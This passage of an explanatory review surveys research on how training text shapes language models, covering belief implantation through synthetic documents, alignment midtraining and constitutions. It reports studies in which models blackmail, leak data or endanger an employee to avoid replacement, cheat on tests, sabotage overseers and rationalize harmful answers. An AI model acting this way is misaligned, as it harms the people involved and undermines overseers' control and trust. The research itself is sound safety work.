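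In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied what happens when developers repeat the whole training set instead. They found that about four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text, after which the benefit fell quickly. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) sets out their approach, which converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

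*D′* = *U* + *U* × *R** × (1 − e^(−(*E* − 1)/*R**))

*U* is the amount of distinct text, *E* is the number of passes and *R** controls how quickly repeats lose their value. If *R** is 15, which is close to the paper's estimate, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and 40 passes are worth about 15 times. More passes can never raise the total above 16 times the original text.

In this formula, extra passes eventually stop helping but never do harm. The newer *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), however, finds that repeated text continues to teach the model something but also causes overfitting, in which the model fits the training text at the expense of other text. The harm from overfitting grows faster than the number of repeats, and it rises more steeply for larger models and smaller collections of text, so four passes is not a safe limit for every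 model.

A short statement of values would normally be a tiny part of a training set, so the more relevant experiments repeat only some of the documents. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. In each run, 90% of the training text was new and 10% came from a pool of repeated documents. They varied only the size of the pool, repeating smaller pools more times to keep the share at 10%.

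Intermediate amounts of repetition did the most harm. The largest model did worst with about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times, when it predicted new text only as well as a model trained without repetition on two-thirds of the computing power. The smallest model did worst with about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times, which wasted about a fifth of its computing power.

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the same pattern in a simple statistical model, where it comes from a trade-off between fitting the repeated examples and generalizing to others. Judging by the loss calculation, the extremes probably do less damage because a large pool repeated a few times is almost like new text, while a tiny pool is soon memorized and then has little further effect on the model. But these models are very small by current standards, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to what would happen in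 a commercial one. The experiment also measured only how well the models predicted other text, not what they had learned from the repeated documents.

Repetition can work better after pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when developers fine-tune models on long worked examples of reasoning, repeating examples can be better than adding new ones. But these examples show the model how to do something, which a creed mostly doesn't.

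### Repeating the same content in different words

A model that can recite a passage may be unable to answer a simple question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. The researchers trained small models on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them with questions about the other half.

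With one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. Yet they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, mostly those about dates of birth, which always came straight after the name. Larger models didn't solve the problem, even after seeing each biography 1,350 times.

The researchers then varied the biographies without adding any facts.

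| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words but with the sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the model's internal activity. When the model had trained on only one biography per person, the classifier could almost never identify the employer until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had learned to predict the company from the combination of birthday, birthplace and university, not from the person's name. Similarly, some people have to sing half the alphabet to remember whether Q comes before S. When the model had trained on reworded and shuffled biographies, it had linked the facts to the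 person's name.

Mixing questions and answers into the original training, instead of leaving them until later, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with one biography per person. Varied biographies of some people also improved the models' answers about people with only one. This suggests that a model trained on the whole internet might learn more from a single wording than these small models did, since its training data covers many other subjects in varied forms.

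In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on ordinary text, the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. They then gave it 4,609 multiple-choice questions without letting it look at the texts.

The model answered 39.5% correctly before any extra training. Training it on the original texts made it slightly worse, and training it on many rephrasings of them soon brought diminishing returns. In a third method, called EntiGraph, a stronger model listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote new passages about how pairs and groups of three were related. This expanded the original 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, and training on them raised accuracy to 56.2%. That gain was about 80% of what the original model gained when it could search the texts while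 answering.

EntiGraph was useful without needing to add facts. If one chapter says that Anna is Boris's sister and another says that Boris owns the mill, a new passage can say that Anna's brother owns the mill, which gives the model a direct link between two things that were pages apart. Yang and colleagues' mathematical account of the method implies that rearranging a text can only teach a model what follows from it. A thousand articles about a vague rule on honesty will therefore not make the rule precise unless their writers fill in the gaps.

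### How deeply a model holds a fact

Answering questions correctly is still some way from acting on the answers. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed tests of what they call belief depth. They implanted false facts in models, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and looked for three signs of belief:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the fact when nobody asks about it? They had it write code for a smart oven, for instance, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.
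- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to the fact under challenge? They warned it that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** Does the model's internal activity look as it does for true statements? They checked this with probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones.

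They used these tests to compare three ways of implanting 24 false facts, mainly in a model with 70 billion parameters. With a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation, the model used the fact in its work but often gave it up when challenged. Editing the parameters where the model seemed to store the fact worked poorly on most tests. Synthetic document training worked best. The researchers had a model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that assumed the fact was true, then trained on these along with an equal number of ordinary web pages. These facts usually passed all three kinds of test, unless they contradicted something basic such as the law of gravity.

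Even then, the implanted facts differed somewhat from ordinary knowledge. Probes trained specifically to detect them could distinguish all but the most plausible ones from true statements. A web search result that contradicted an implanted fact also greatly reduced the model's adherence to it. False search results could just as easily lead a model without this training to abandon a true belief, so this failure is less serious than it sounds.

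Varying the repeated text had the largest effect on how broadly models could apply what they learned. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how varied they were. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well as the others on direct questions but much worse when they had to apply the fact indirectly, so testing only direct questions would have missed the benefit of variety.

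Generality and robustness match tests of internalization, since the first concerns new situations and the second concerns contrary pressure. Slocum and colleagues also came close to testing whether a belief holds when acting on it has a downside, by creating situations where the false answer would harm someone. A model they had only told to pretend dropped the moderately plausible facts much more often than a model trained on documents. But they studied only beliefs about facts, and point out that safety researchers may need to implant norms as well.

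A claim that a model states reliably can still have little effect on its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models favoured the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

The researchers then used the models' answers in a guessing game. The game had eight cities, and the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was among four of those cities. A fixed rule then picked the city that best matched the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after training on false statements than after the same training on true ones.

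The game somewhat understates the influence of the false statements, because its rule was designed to correct one wrong answer. But even on a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model gave the false answer only 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after training on true statements. So models can give a false answer almost every time in one format but usually not act on it in another.

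This looks quite different from Slocum and colleagues' results. Their models were mostly larger, their documents were far more varied, and few of their facts were as obviously false as Berlin being the capital of France. No experiment has separated these possible explanations, but a developer would be unwise to rely on short, uniform statements.

The belief tests can also lose their value if developers train models to pass them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document stating its fact at the top. They wanted the model to treat any new fact placed there as its own knowledge. After training on 10,000 facts, the model did so on 86% of simple questions, up from 9% before, but it abandoned the fact under pressure more often than a model trained on documents about one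 fact.

The researchers then rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning where it came from. It did better on several tests, but they acknowledge that these results are harder to trust because the training had targeted one of their main measures of belief. The model may have learned to leave out the source without believing the fact any more than before.

### Text that says it is false

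A corpus about values may need to include examples of bad conduct or mistaken beliefs, but labeling them does little to stop a model from learning them. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked directly, the models recognized the documents as untrustworthy. Training still implanted the plausible false claims about as well as it did without the notice, which made a difference only for the most far-fetched claims.

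Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found the same problem with fictional claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The documents began and ended with strongly worded warnings. People do respond to strong warnings, but after training, an 8-billion-parameter model identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time, no better than after training on the documents without warnings.

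Penman suggests that the warnings may have little influence because they are so short compared with the documents. Training also rewards a model for predicting every sentence about Sheeran's victory, regardless of the warning. Penman trained a separate network to alter the adjustments made to the model during training, rather than changing the text. With this method, models identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time, even though the documents had no warnings. The method has been tested on only one base model, but the difference is large.

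Consistency seems to matter more than any sign of reliability. Slocum and colleagues found that attributing the claims in their documents to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody made little difference, but removing contradictions between the documents made the implanted facts much stronger. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on contradictory data did not filter out a false rule if it was coherent.

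One kind of label did work. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began by stating that a set of facts was false and instructing the model to pretend they were true. The model's answers there all assumed that the facts were true, but when the researchers later removed the instruction, it no longer treated them as true. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The husband who says the creed for his wife's sake may be doing something similar, and if so, more practice would only make him better at playing the part.

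## Experiments that train language models on text about values

A model can recite a value without acting on it, so researchers who train models on text about values test what the models choose as well as what they know. They usually test choices by inventing a situation where a model could gain something by behaving badly. Nearly all of these experiments date from 2026, and their results differ on how much effect the training has.

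### Stories about how AIs behave

The web has many stories and essays about AIs that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. A model that learns from them how AIs usually behave might do the same once developers make it an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text mixed with about 1% machine-written documents, such as news reports, lectures and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

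The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. The worse action always had some appeal for an AI, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. For 2,671 of the questions, they had written documents about similar situations, an average of about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the worse action.

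| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It also worked on the textbook questions, so the model had not just memorized the right answers to particular dilemmas. The advantage remained after all four models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the good examples chose the worse action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

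However, both sets of questions used the same two-option format and covered similar dangers, and choosing the better option had no downside for the model. The model may have learned mainly which answer an AI is supposed to give.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a more capable model, similar to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (roughly 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, in which a model practises mathematics, coding and other tasks with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

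The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, though the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. The effect faded in tests that were less like the documents. In conversations that might lead a model to deceive a user or give harmful advice, the copy trained on good examples mostly scored about the same as the copy trained on bad ones. In agentic tests, where a model carries out a task over several steps and could falsify a log or cheat on a coding problem, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

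Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of documents, roughly 16 times as many as OpenAI, and spread them throughout training. They found that adding documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, so OpenAI's later start probably doesn't explain its weaker results, though the long reasoning training might. But the two teams' results agree where they measured the same thing, and only OpenAI tested models on conduct far from the documents. OpenAI's experiment doesn't show whether the documents would have made ordinary safety training more effective.

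The bad examples did surprisingly little harm in either experiment. In OpenAI's conversation tests, the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AIs scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither kind of document, and it scored best on one test. After post-training, Tice and colleagues' model trained with the bad examples also made fewer bad choices than the one trained with ordinary text. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misconduct may make the subject more salient to a model, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. If so, part of the benefit of the good examples may come from their topic rather than the behaviour they depict.

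### Explaining the values behind a rule

Stories that show what an AI does may leave the model to infer the AI's values, but developers can also state and explain those values. Several companies have written a model spec or constitution, a document that describes how their models should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) generated many documents discussing such a spec and trained models on them after pretraining, before any training on example conversations.

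The researchers first tested this with cheese preferences. An assistant that says it prefers cream cheese to Brie might favour affordable things, favour American things, or just like cream cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability and another that explained the same preferences by pro-American values. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on documents about a different spec, then trained both on the same conversations about cheese.

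The two copies generalized differently from the same conversations about cheese. The first preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture. Models trained on only the documents shifted less. The models seem to have learned from the documents which broader values the cheese preferences reflected.

This result may depend on the model. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to know whether documents changed what a model learned from the cheese conversations, or just made it more pro-American by themselves. To separate these, they calculated:

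interaction = (documents and cheese) − (cheese only) − (documents only) + (neither)

Each term measures how strongly a model shows the value after that training. If the effects of documents and conversations simply add up, the result is zero. Of the 12 results (six models, two values), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In three models, the pro-American documents had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations. Baines and colleagues ran each condition only once and had to reconstruct some of the data, but the effect evidently does not appear in every model.

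Li and colleagues also tested whether the method could reduce harmful actions. They put a model in charge of a company's email, where it discovers that the company may replace it and that it could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. To behave well, the model has to accept being replaced. The spec for this experiment explained why fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about it. The example conversations were simple exchanges with a user, quite unlike the test. The table shows how often two models took a harmful action.

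| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor example conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents and conversations together had a much larger effect than either alone. The documents also cut the number of example conversations needed to reach a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. But with enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3's rate came close to zero with or without the documents. When Baines and colleagues ran their own tests on the released models, they got similar figures for Qwen2.5, but Qwen3 with documents took a harmful action 11% of the time, not much less than the 14% without them. The large benefit is therefore better established for Qwen2.5 than for Qwen3.

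Li and colleagues then compared three versions of a spec, all with the same five rules. The first stated the rules with no explanation, the second explained the values behind them, and the third broke them down into many more specific rules. The second and third were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training text for each version.

Adding reasons and adding subrules both reduced harmful actions. Reasons did more to prevent what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the policy misuse rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. A model can still reinterpret a detailed list of rules, and including the reason for each rule may make that harder.

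### Reasons and demonstrations at Anthropic

Anthropic has used similar methods on the Claude models it releases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that followed results from a test set in a fictional company. In the test, an AI that manages the company's email learns that it will soon be shut down and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic, sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

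Researchers trained an experimental model on documents about Claude's constitution mixed with fictional stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. They included the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, so a reader could see why it acted as it did. The researchers don't know whether including the thoughts mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

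The researchers learned more about reasons from a separate experiment with example responses. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%.

They then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and to be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The AI had resisted every temptation in the earlier examples, often by ignoring the chance to misbehave and getting on with its work. Its behavior was no better in the new examples, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations. Training on the new examples reduced the rate to about 3%, and expanding them to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about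 1%.

In another set of conversations, a user asks for advice about their own ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct, so it had probably learned something more general than how to pass the three tests.

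The quality of the advice mattered. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the starting rate. This makes it harder to say that the reasons in the answers caused the improvement, because the extra instructions and the rewriting could also have changed the answers' tone, caution and attention to detail. The experiments do show that repeating the right action thousands of times can have less effect than a smaller number of well-written discussions of what to do.

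### Knowing a text and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorize the constitution without internalizing it, so they compared experimental models trained on different amounts and mixtures of constitution documents, followed by a little generic chat training. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also answered open-ended questions more in line with it, and they blackmailed less. The researchers conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content".

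This is reasonable evidence that a model's knowledge and behavior improve together as it trains on more documents. But a correlation across models doesn't show that any one model's knowledge guides its behavior, and later training could make the two diverge again.

The researchers also found that, even after training, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. They take this as a sign that the models did not fully identify with the Claude character. The gap persisted when the researchers added high-quality examples of an assistant answering in line with the constitution, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. These results suggest that a model can learn much about a character's values without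 always applying them when it speaks for itself.

Closing the gap would not prove that a model had made the values its own, since developers can train that answer too. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in the constitution. Because training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, the company doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right.

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind wrote a short list of good traits and trained Gemini 3 Flash on forum threads, emails and research papers describing a Gemini that had them. The first models trained on these documents got better at naming the traits when asked questions such as "What are three important values?", but did not reliably show them in conversation. After the team improved the documents, training on them helped on most tests of conduct, including ones in which another model put pressure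 on Gemini over several turns. Training on example conversations helped on all the conduct tests, but was less effective than the documents at teaching the model to name the traits.

Repetition also caused a problem for the team. It wanted to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it wrote many conversations in which the assistant did so. Each conversation was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when a user asked "What is 1+1?" A data set that contains only situations where a trait is appropriate doesn't teach a model when the trait is inappropriate. The team had to search for such patterns across the whole data set because no single example showed them.

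The descriptions of two values are also a poor guide to whether training a model on one will strengthen the other. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of one value at a time, for 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how each model's support for other values changed. Similarity between the values' descriptions barely predicted these changes, with a correlation of 0.05. Predictions based on a model's internal activity as it applied the values to particular cases did much better, with a correlation of 0.45, although that still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

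### A charter and 164 examples

In their main experiment, Baines and colleagues tested value documents against later training. They invented a sea-trading world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. Under the clerks' charter, each voyage goes to the crew with the fewest voyages that year among those skilled enough for it, with further rules for ties. The charter never mentions price, but a clerk with a different motive might hire the cheapest crew.

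The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on documents about clerks devoted to the charter, a second copy on documents about clerks devoted to profit, and a control copy on unrelated text. They then trained all three on 8,192 examples of assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, so the examples fitted either motive. When they tested the models on cases where the two motives led to different crews, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for the control. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined how the model generalized from ambiguous examples.

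Then the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) so that the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter. After this training, the charter copy followed the charter only 13% of the time. The same number of examples in the other direction reduced the profit copy's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

It was hard to tell the charter copy with the 164 examples from the version without them through conversation alone. Both versions answered questions about the charter's clauses equally well, listed the criteria when asked how they would pick a crew, and said at about the same rate that they preferred following rules to maximizing profit. Similarly, a churchgoer may know the creed but not think of it outside church.

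The researchers trained several series of models on different amounts of text about the charter. Adding more documents did little to protect the models' adherence to it. The table shows how often the models in three of these series followed the charter.

| Model | Tokens of midtraining | Examples that fit both motives | With 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 million | 18% | 7% |
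| Gemma 3 12B | 5 million | 39% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 million | 48% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% | 17% |

Training on more charter documents usually made models follow the charter more often when nothing contradicted the documents, at least until GLM-4.5-Air reached about 90%. When 164 examples contradicted the charter documents, even a billion tokens of documents made little difference. Direct examples were far more efficient than documents. A control copy of Gemma 3 12B trained on 164 examples that clearly favoured the charter, but on no charter documents, followed it 65% of the time, the same rate as a copy trained on 50 million tokens of documents and no such examples.

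The result is less strange than the 2% figure makes it sound, because the other 98% of the examples fitted either motive. Every example that distinguished between the two motives favoured profit. A new clerk who saw her employer break the charter 164 times, and never saw it put ahead of price, might reasonably conclude that nobody took it seriously. But the imbalance isn't the whole explanation, because the documents also lost most of their influence when a tenth of the examples favoured the charter and another tenth favoured profit.

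Baines and colleagues ran a fairer version of Li and colleagues' email experiment, in which the remaining examples actively supported the spec. With no conflicting examples, Qwen2.5 took a harmful action 6% of the time if it had trained on the documents and 44% if it had not. When 2% of the examples went against the spec, the rates rose to 31% and 65%. At 20%, the model trained on the documents reached 67%, as high as before any of this training. Qwen3 did not return to its starting point until 80% of the examples went against the spec. Training on the documents can therefore reduce the damage from conflicting examples without fully preventing it.

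The charter experiment also tested whether the models would follow the value when doing so cost more. The charter's crew was on average about one and a half times as expensive as the cheapest one. After training on examples that fitted both motives, the charter copy of GLM-4.5-Air kept following the charter as the researchers raised this price difference. After the 164 conflicting examples, it chose the charter's crew less often the more that crew cost.

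### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers want value documents to guide models in situations for which they have no examples. Baines and colleagues tested this with documents that discussed all seven of the charter's rules for choosing crews and example assignments that demonstrated only five. This time every example favoured the charter. The models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%.

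That is a real improvement on rules the models had only read about, but following a safety rule half the time is not good enough for an assistant. The improvement also depended partly on demonstrations, because about half of the documents worked through a particular case, such as four crews competing for one voyage. When the researchers replaced those documents for the two rules with the same amount of general description, both models improved less.

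They saw the same thing when they removed the worked cases for every rule, using examples that fitted both motives. Gemma 3 12B then followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% when the worked cases were included and 22% for the control. Describing the practice in general terms had some effect, but the worked cases seem to have produced most of the improvement over the control.

In a second invented setting, a fictional version of the Python programming language, models became less likely to use undemonstrated rules as they trained on examples of the other rules. A later reinforcement learning experiment increased use of the undemonstrated rules, but only to about 20%, compared with more than 70% for demonstrated rules.

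The training method also mattered. In most of these experiments, the models learned to imitate finished assignments. When the researchers instead had another model, Gemma 4, try assignments and rewarded the correct ones, the charter documents raised charter-following by only about eight percentage points, and the model chose the cheapest crew more than half the time. The rewarded cases again fitted both motives, so the rewards did not favor ignoring the charter.

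Some models could write out their reasoning before they answered. The one trained on the documents often considered the charter's criteria, and sometimes quoted phrases it could have learned only from those documents, but then hired the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

These experiments are limited because Baines and colleagues trained most models only once per condition and used public methods, which they expect are worse than those of AI companies. The charter is also a procedure for taking turns, closer to an office rota than to honesty or kindness. A few bad examples may have less effect on a model that has already been trained on millions of ordinary documents involving honesty. Still, real training data contain many mistakes and inconsistencies, so a value that 164 contrary examples can override would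 be hard to rely on.

### Later training and competing rewards

Models learn from documents about values early in training, and much more training usually follows. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

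Training on unrelated material can erase an advantage. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter model compassion for animals, a value they chose partly because ordinary safety training puts little emphasis on it. They trained one copy of the model on about 3,000 documents that deliberately repeated phrases such as "sentient beings" across many subjects, and another on a similar number of question-and-answer examples. On a 26-question test about dilemmas involving animals, the copy trained on documents scored 77% and the other scored 40%.

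The researchers then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the first copy scored 48% and the second 42%. After 5,000, both scored 52%. The original comparison was tilted in the documents' favor, because the first copy learned from about 27 times as many tokens about compassion as the second. But that imbalance isn't needed to explain why most of the first copy's lead disappeared so quickly, even though the later examples contained no arguments against compassion. The researchers suspect that the order of training may be responsible, since they added the documents to a model that had already learned to be an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs before that stage.

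Rewarding a model for breaking its rules is a harder test. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow a constitution, using documents, example answers and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Halfway through this second training, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model without the constitution training. By the end, the two models differed little.

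The constitution did change how the model explained itself. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model argued in its reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The other model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification at all. Teaching a model rules may therefore give it material for excuses if it later learns to break them. The training also had some lasting effect, since the model still cheated less than the other on short written tasks after the researchers had rewarded it for cheating on programming tasks.

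Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, or none, and found little difference. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that reasons reduce policy misuse, but the reasons in this experiment were peculiar. The model was supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust in American AI, which is a weak reason not to help one user with one small weapon. The experiment also measured whether reasons keep a model following the rules when it is rewarded for breaking them, while Li and colleagues measured behavior without such rewards. Good reasons might do better under the same rewards, but nobody has shown this.

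Training a model on documents can even make the results of later training worse. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging the people who oversee them. One remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, so that it doesn't see itself as a wrongdoer. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tried to teach a 70-billion-parameter model the same idea in advance, using about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

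By the usual measures, the model accepted the idea. It spoke favourably of cheating on tests, applied this view to related questions and defended it in debate. Slocum and colleagues had used much the same checks for implanted facts. The researchers then rewarded the model for cheating. Across four training runs, its scores for general misbehaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models that had learned to cheat without the documents. However, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the general misbehaviour, so the idea itself did not cause the problem.

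The documents worked when Jose and Stastny used them to link cheating to particular ethical positions with which it had no previous association. Models that learned to cheat after this training then expressed those positions. They conclude that documents can give a model a new association more reliably than they can break an old one. The belief that cheats are untrustworthy appears in an enormous amount of human writing, and training on 56,000 documents that contradicted it taught the model what to say about cheating but did not change what the model learned from cheating.

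## Which human findings plausibly carry over to training corpora

Resemblances between people and models are easy to find and easy to overrate. For example, a model that praises a value and then acts against it looks much like the husband who recites the creed. A human finding bears on training if its mechanism has a counterpart there, or if an experiment on models shows the same pattern, though a shared pattern does not prove a shared mechanism. When people read trivia repeatedly, their truth ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of viewings, and a model's memorization of a passage also rises with the logarithm of the number of copies. But the people were judging whether a statement was true, while the models were completing it, so the human curve is no evidence that a model believes what it has read many times.

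If people and models show the same pattern but don't share the mechanism behind it, a developer can rely on the model experiment and ignore the human one. A shared mechanism would be more useful, because developers could then use research on people to predict the results of experiments that nobody has yet run on models.

### Reasons for a rule

People seem to apply a value more widely when they know what it is for. In Kelman's 1960 study, opinions that listeners had connected with personal responsibility carried over more readily to other issues. In a study by Deci and colleagues, a meaningful reason was one of the supports that kept participants working at a dull task. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because both studies were short and neither compared the same moral rule with and without a reason.

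The likely mechanism has a counterpart in training. A hospital porter who knows only that he must not lend out the master key won't know what to do about a propped-open door. If he also knows that the rule protects patients from strangers, he can work it out. Text that explains a rule similarly links it to the relevant features of a case, and learning that link can help a model predict such text.

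Most of the model evidence agrees. Li and colleagues' models reinterpreted their rules less often when the training text explained them, and Kutasov and colleagues got much better conduct from examples that discussed ethics than from examples that only showed the right action. The main exception comes from Khursheed and colleagues, who found that reasons made little difference once they rewarded a model for harmful answers. However, a model that had never learned the rule against harm resisted those rewards about as long as the others, so the rule was contributing little that a reason could strengthen. They also ran this training on only one model per constitution.

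Reasons therefore probably help models extend rules to new cases, as they seem to do for people. Nobody has shown that reasons help a model keep a rule when training rewards breaking it.

### Conduct, and what it costs

In Bryan and Walbek's study, children copied what an adult did with his prizes more than what he said about generosity. Surveys of religious upbringing suggest the same, though they depend on people's memories of their parents. Human studies give good evidence of imitation over an afternoon, but weaker evidence of values that last into adulthood.

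Models also learn more when the text shows the value in use. When Baines and colleagues replaced worked cases with general description, their models followed the charter much less. Tice and colleagues wrote documents about well-behaved AIs that described both what the AI chose and why it avoided the alternative, so we can't tell from their results how much showing the conduct added.

Demonstrations probably affect models differently, though, by giving them examples to imitate, regardless of what the person or AI in the story gave up. In Henrich's theory, a sacrifice persuades onlookers because it is evidence that the speaker is sincere. Such evidence seems to have little effect on models, at least for facts. Slocum and colleagues found that making poor documents more consistent with a claim, or having them state it more directly, helped training much more than making them look realistic.

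Sacrifice may still matter for another reason. A story about an AI that tells the truth when honesty is convenient fits an honest motive and a self-serving one equally well. If the AI loses something by telling the truth, only the honest motive fits. Baines and colleagues found that a few examples that separated two motives had more influence than thousands that fitted both. It would therefore make sense to write demonstrations in which the value and self-interest conflict. Baines and colleagues varied the sacrifice involved in following the charter when they tested their models, but nobody has yet varied it in the training documents while keeping everything else the same.

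### Examples that contradict the value

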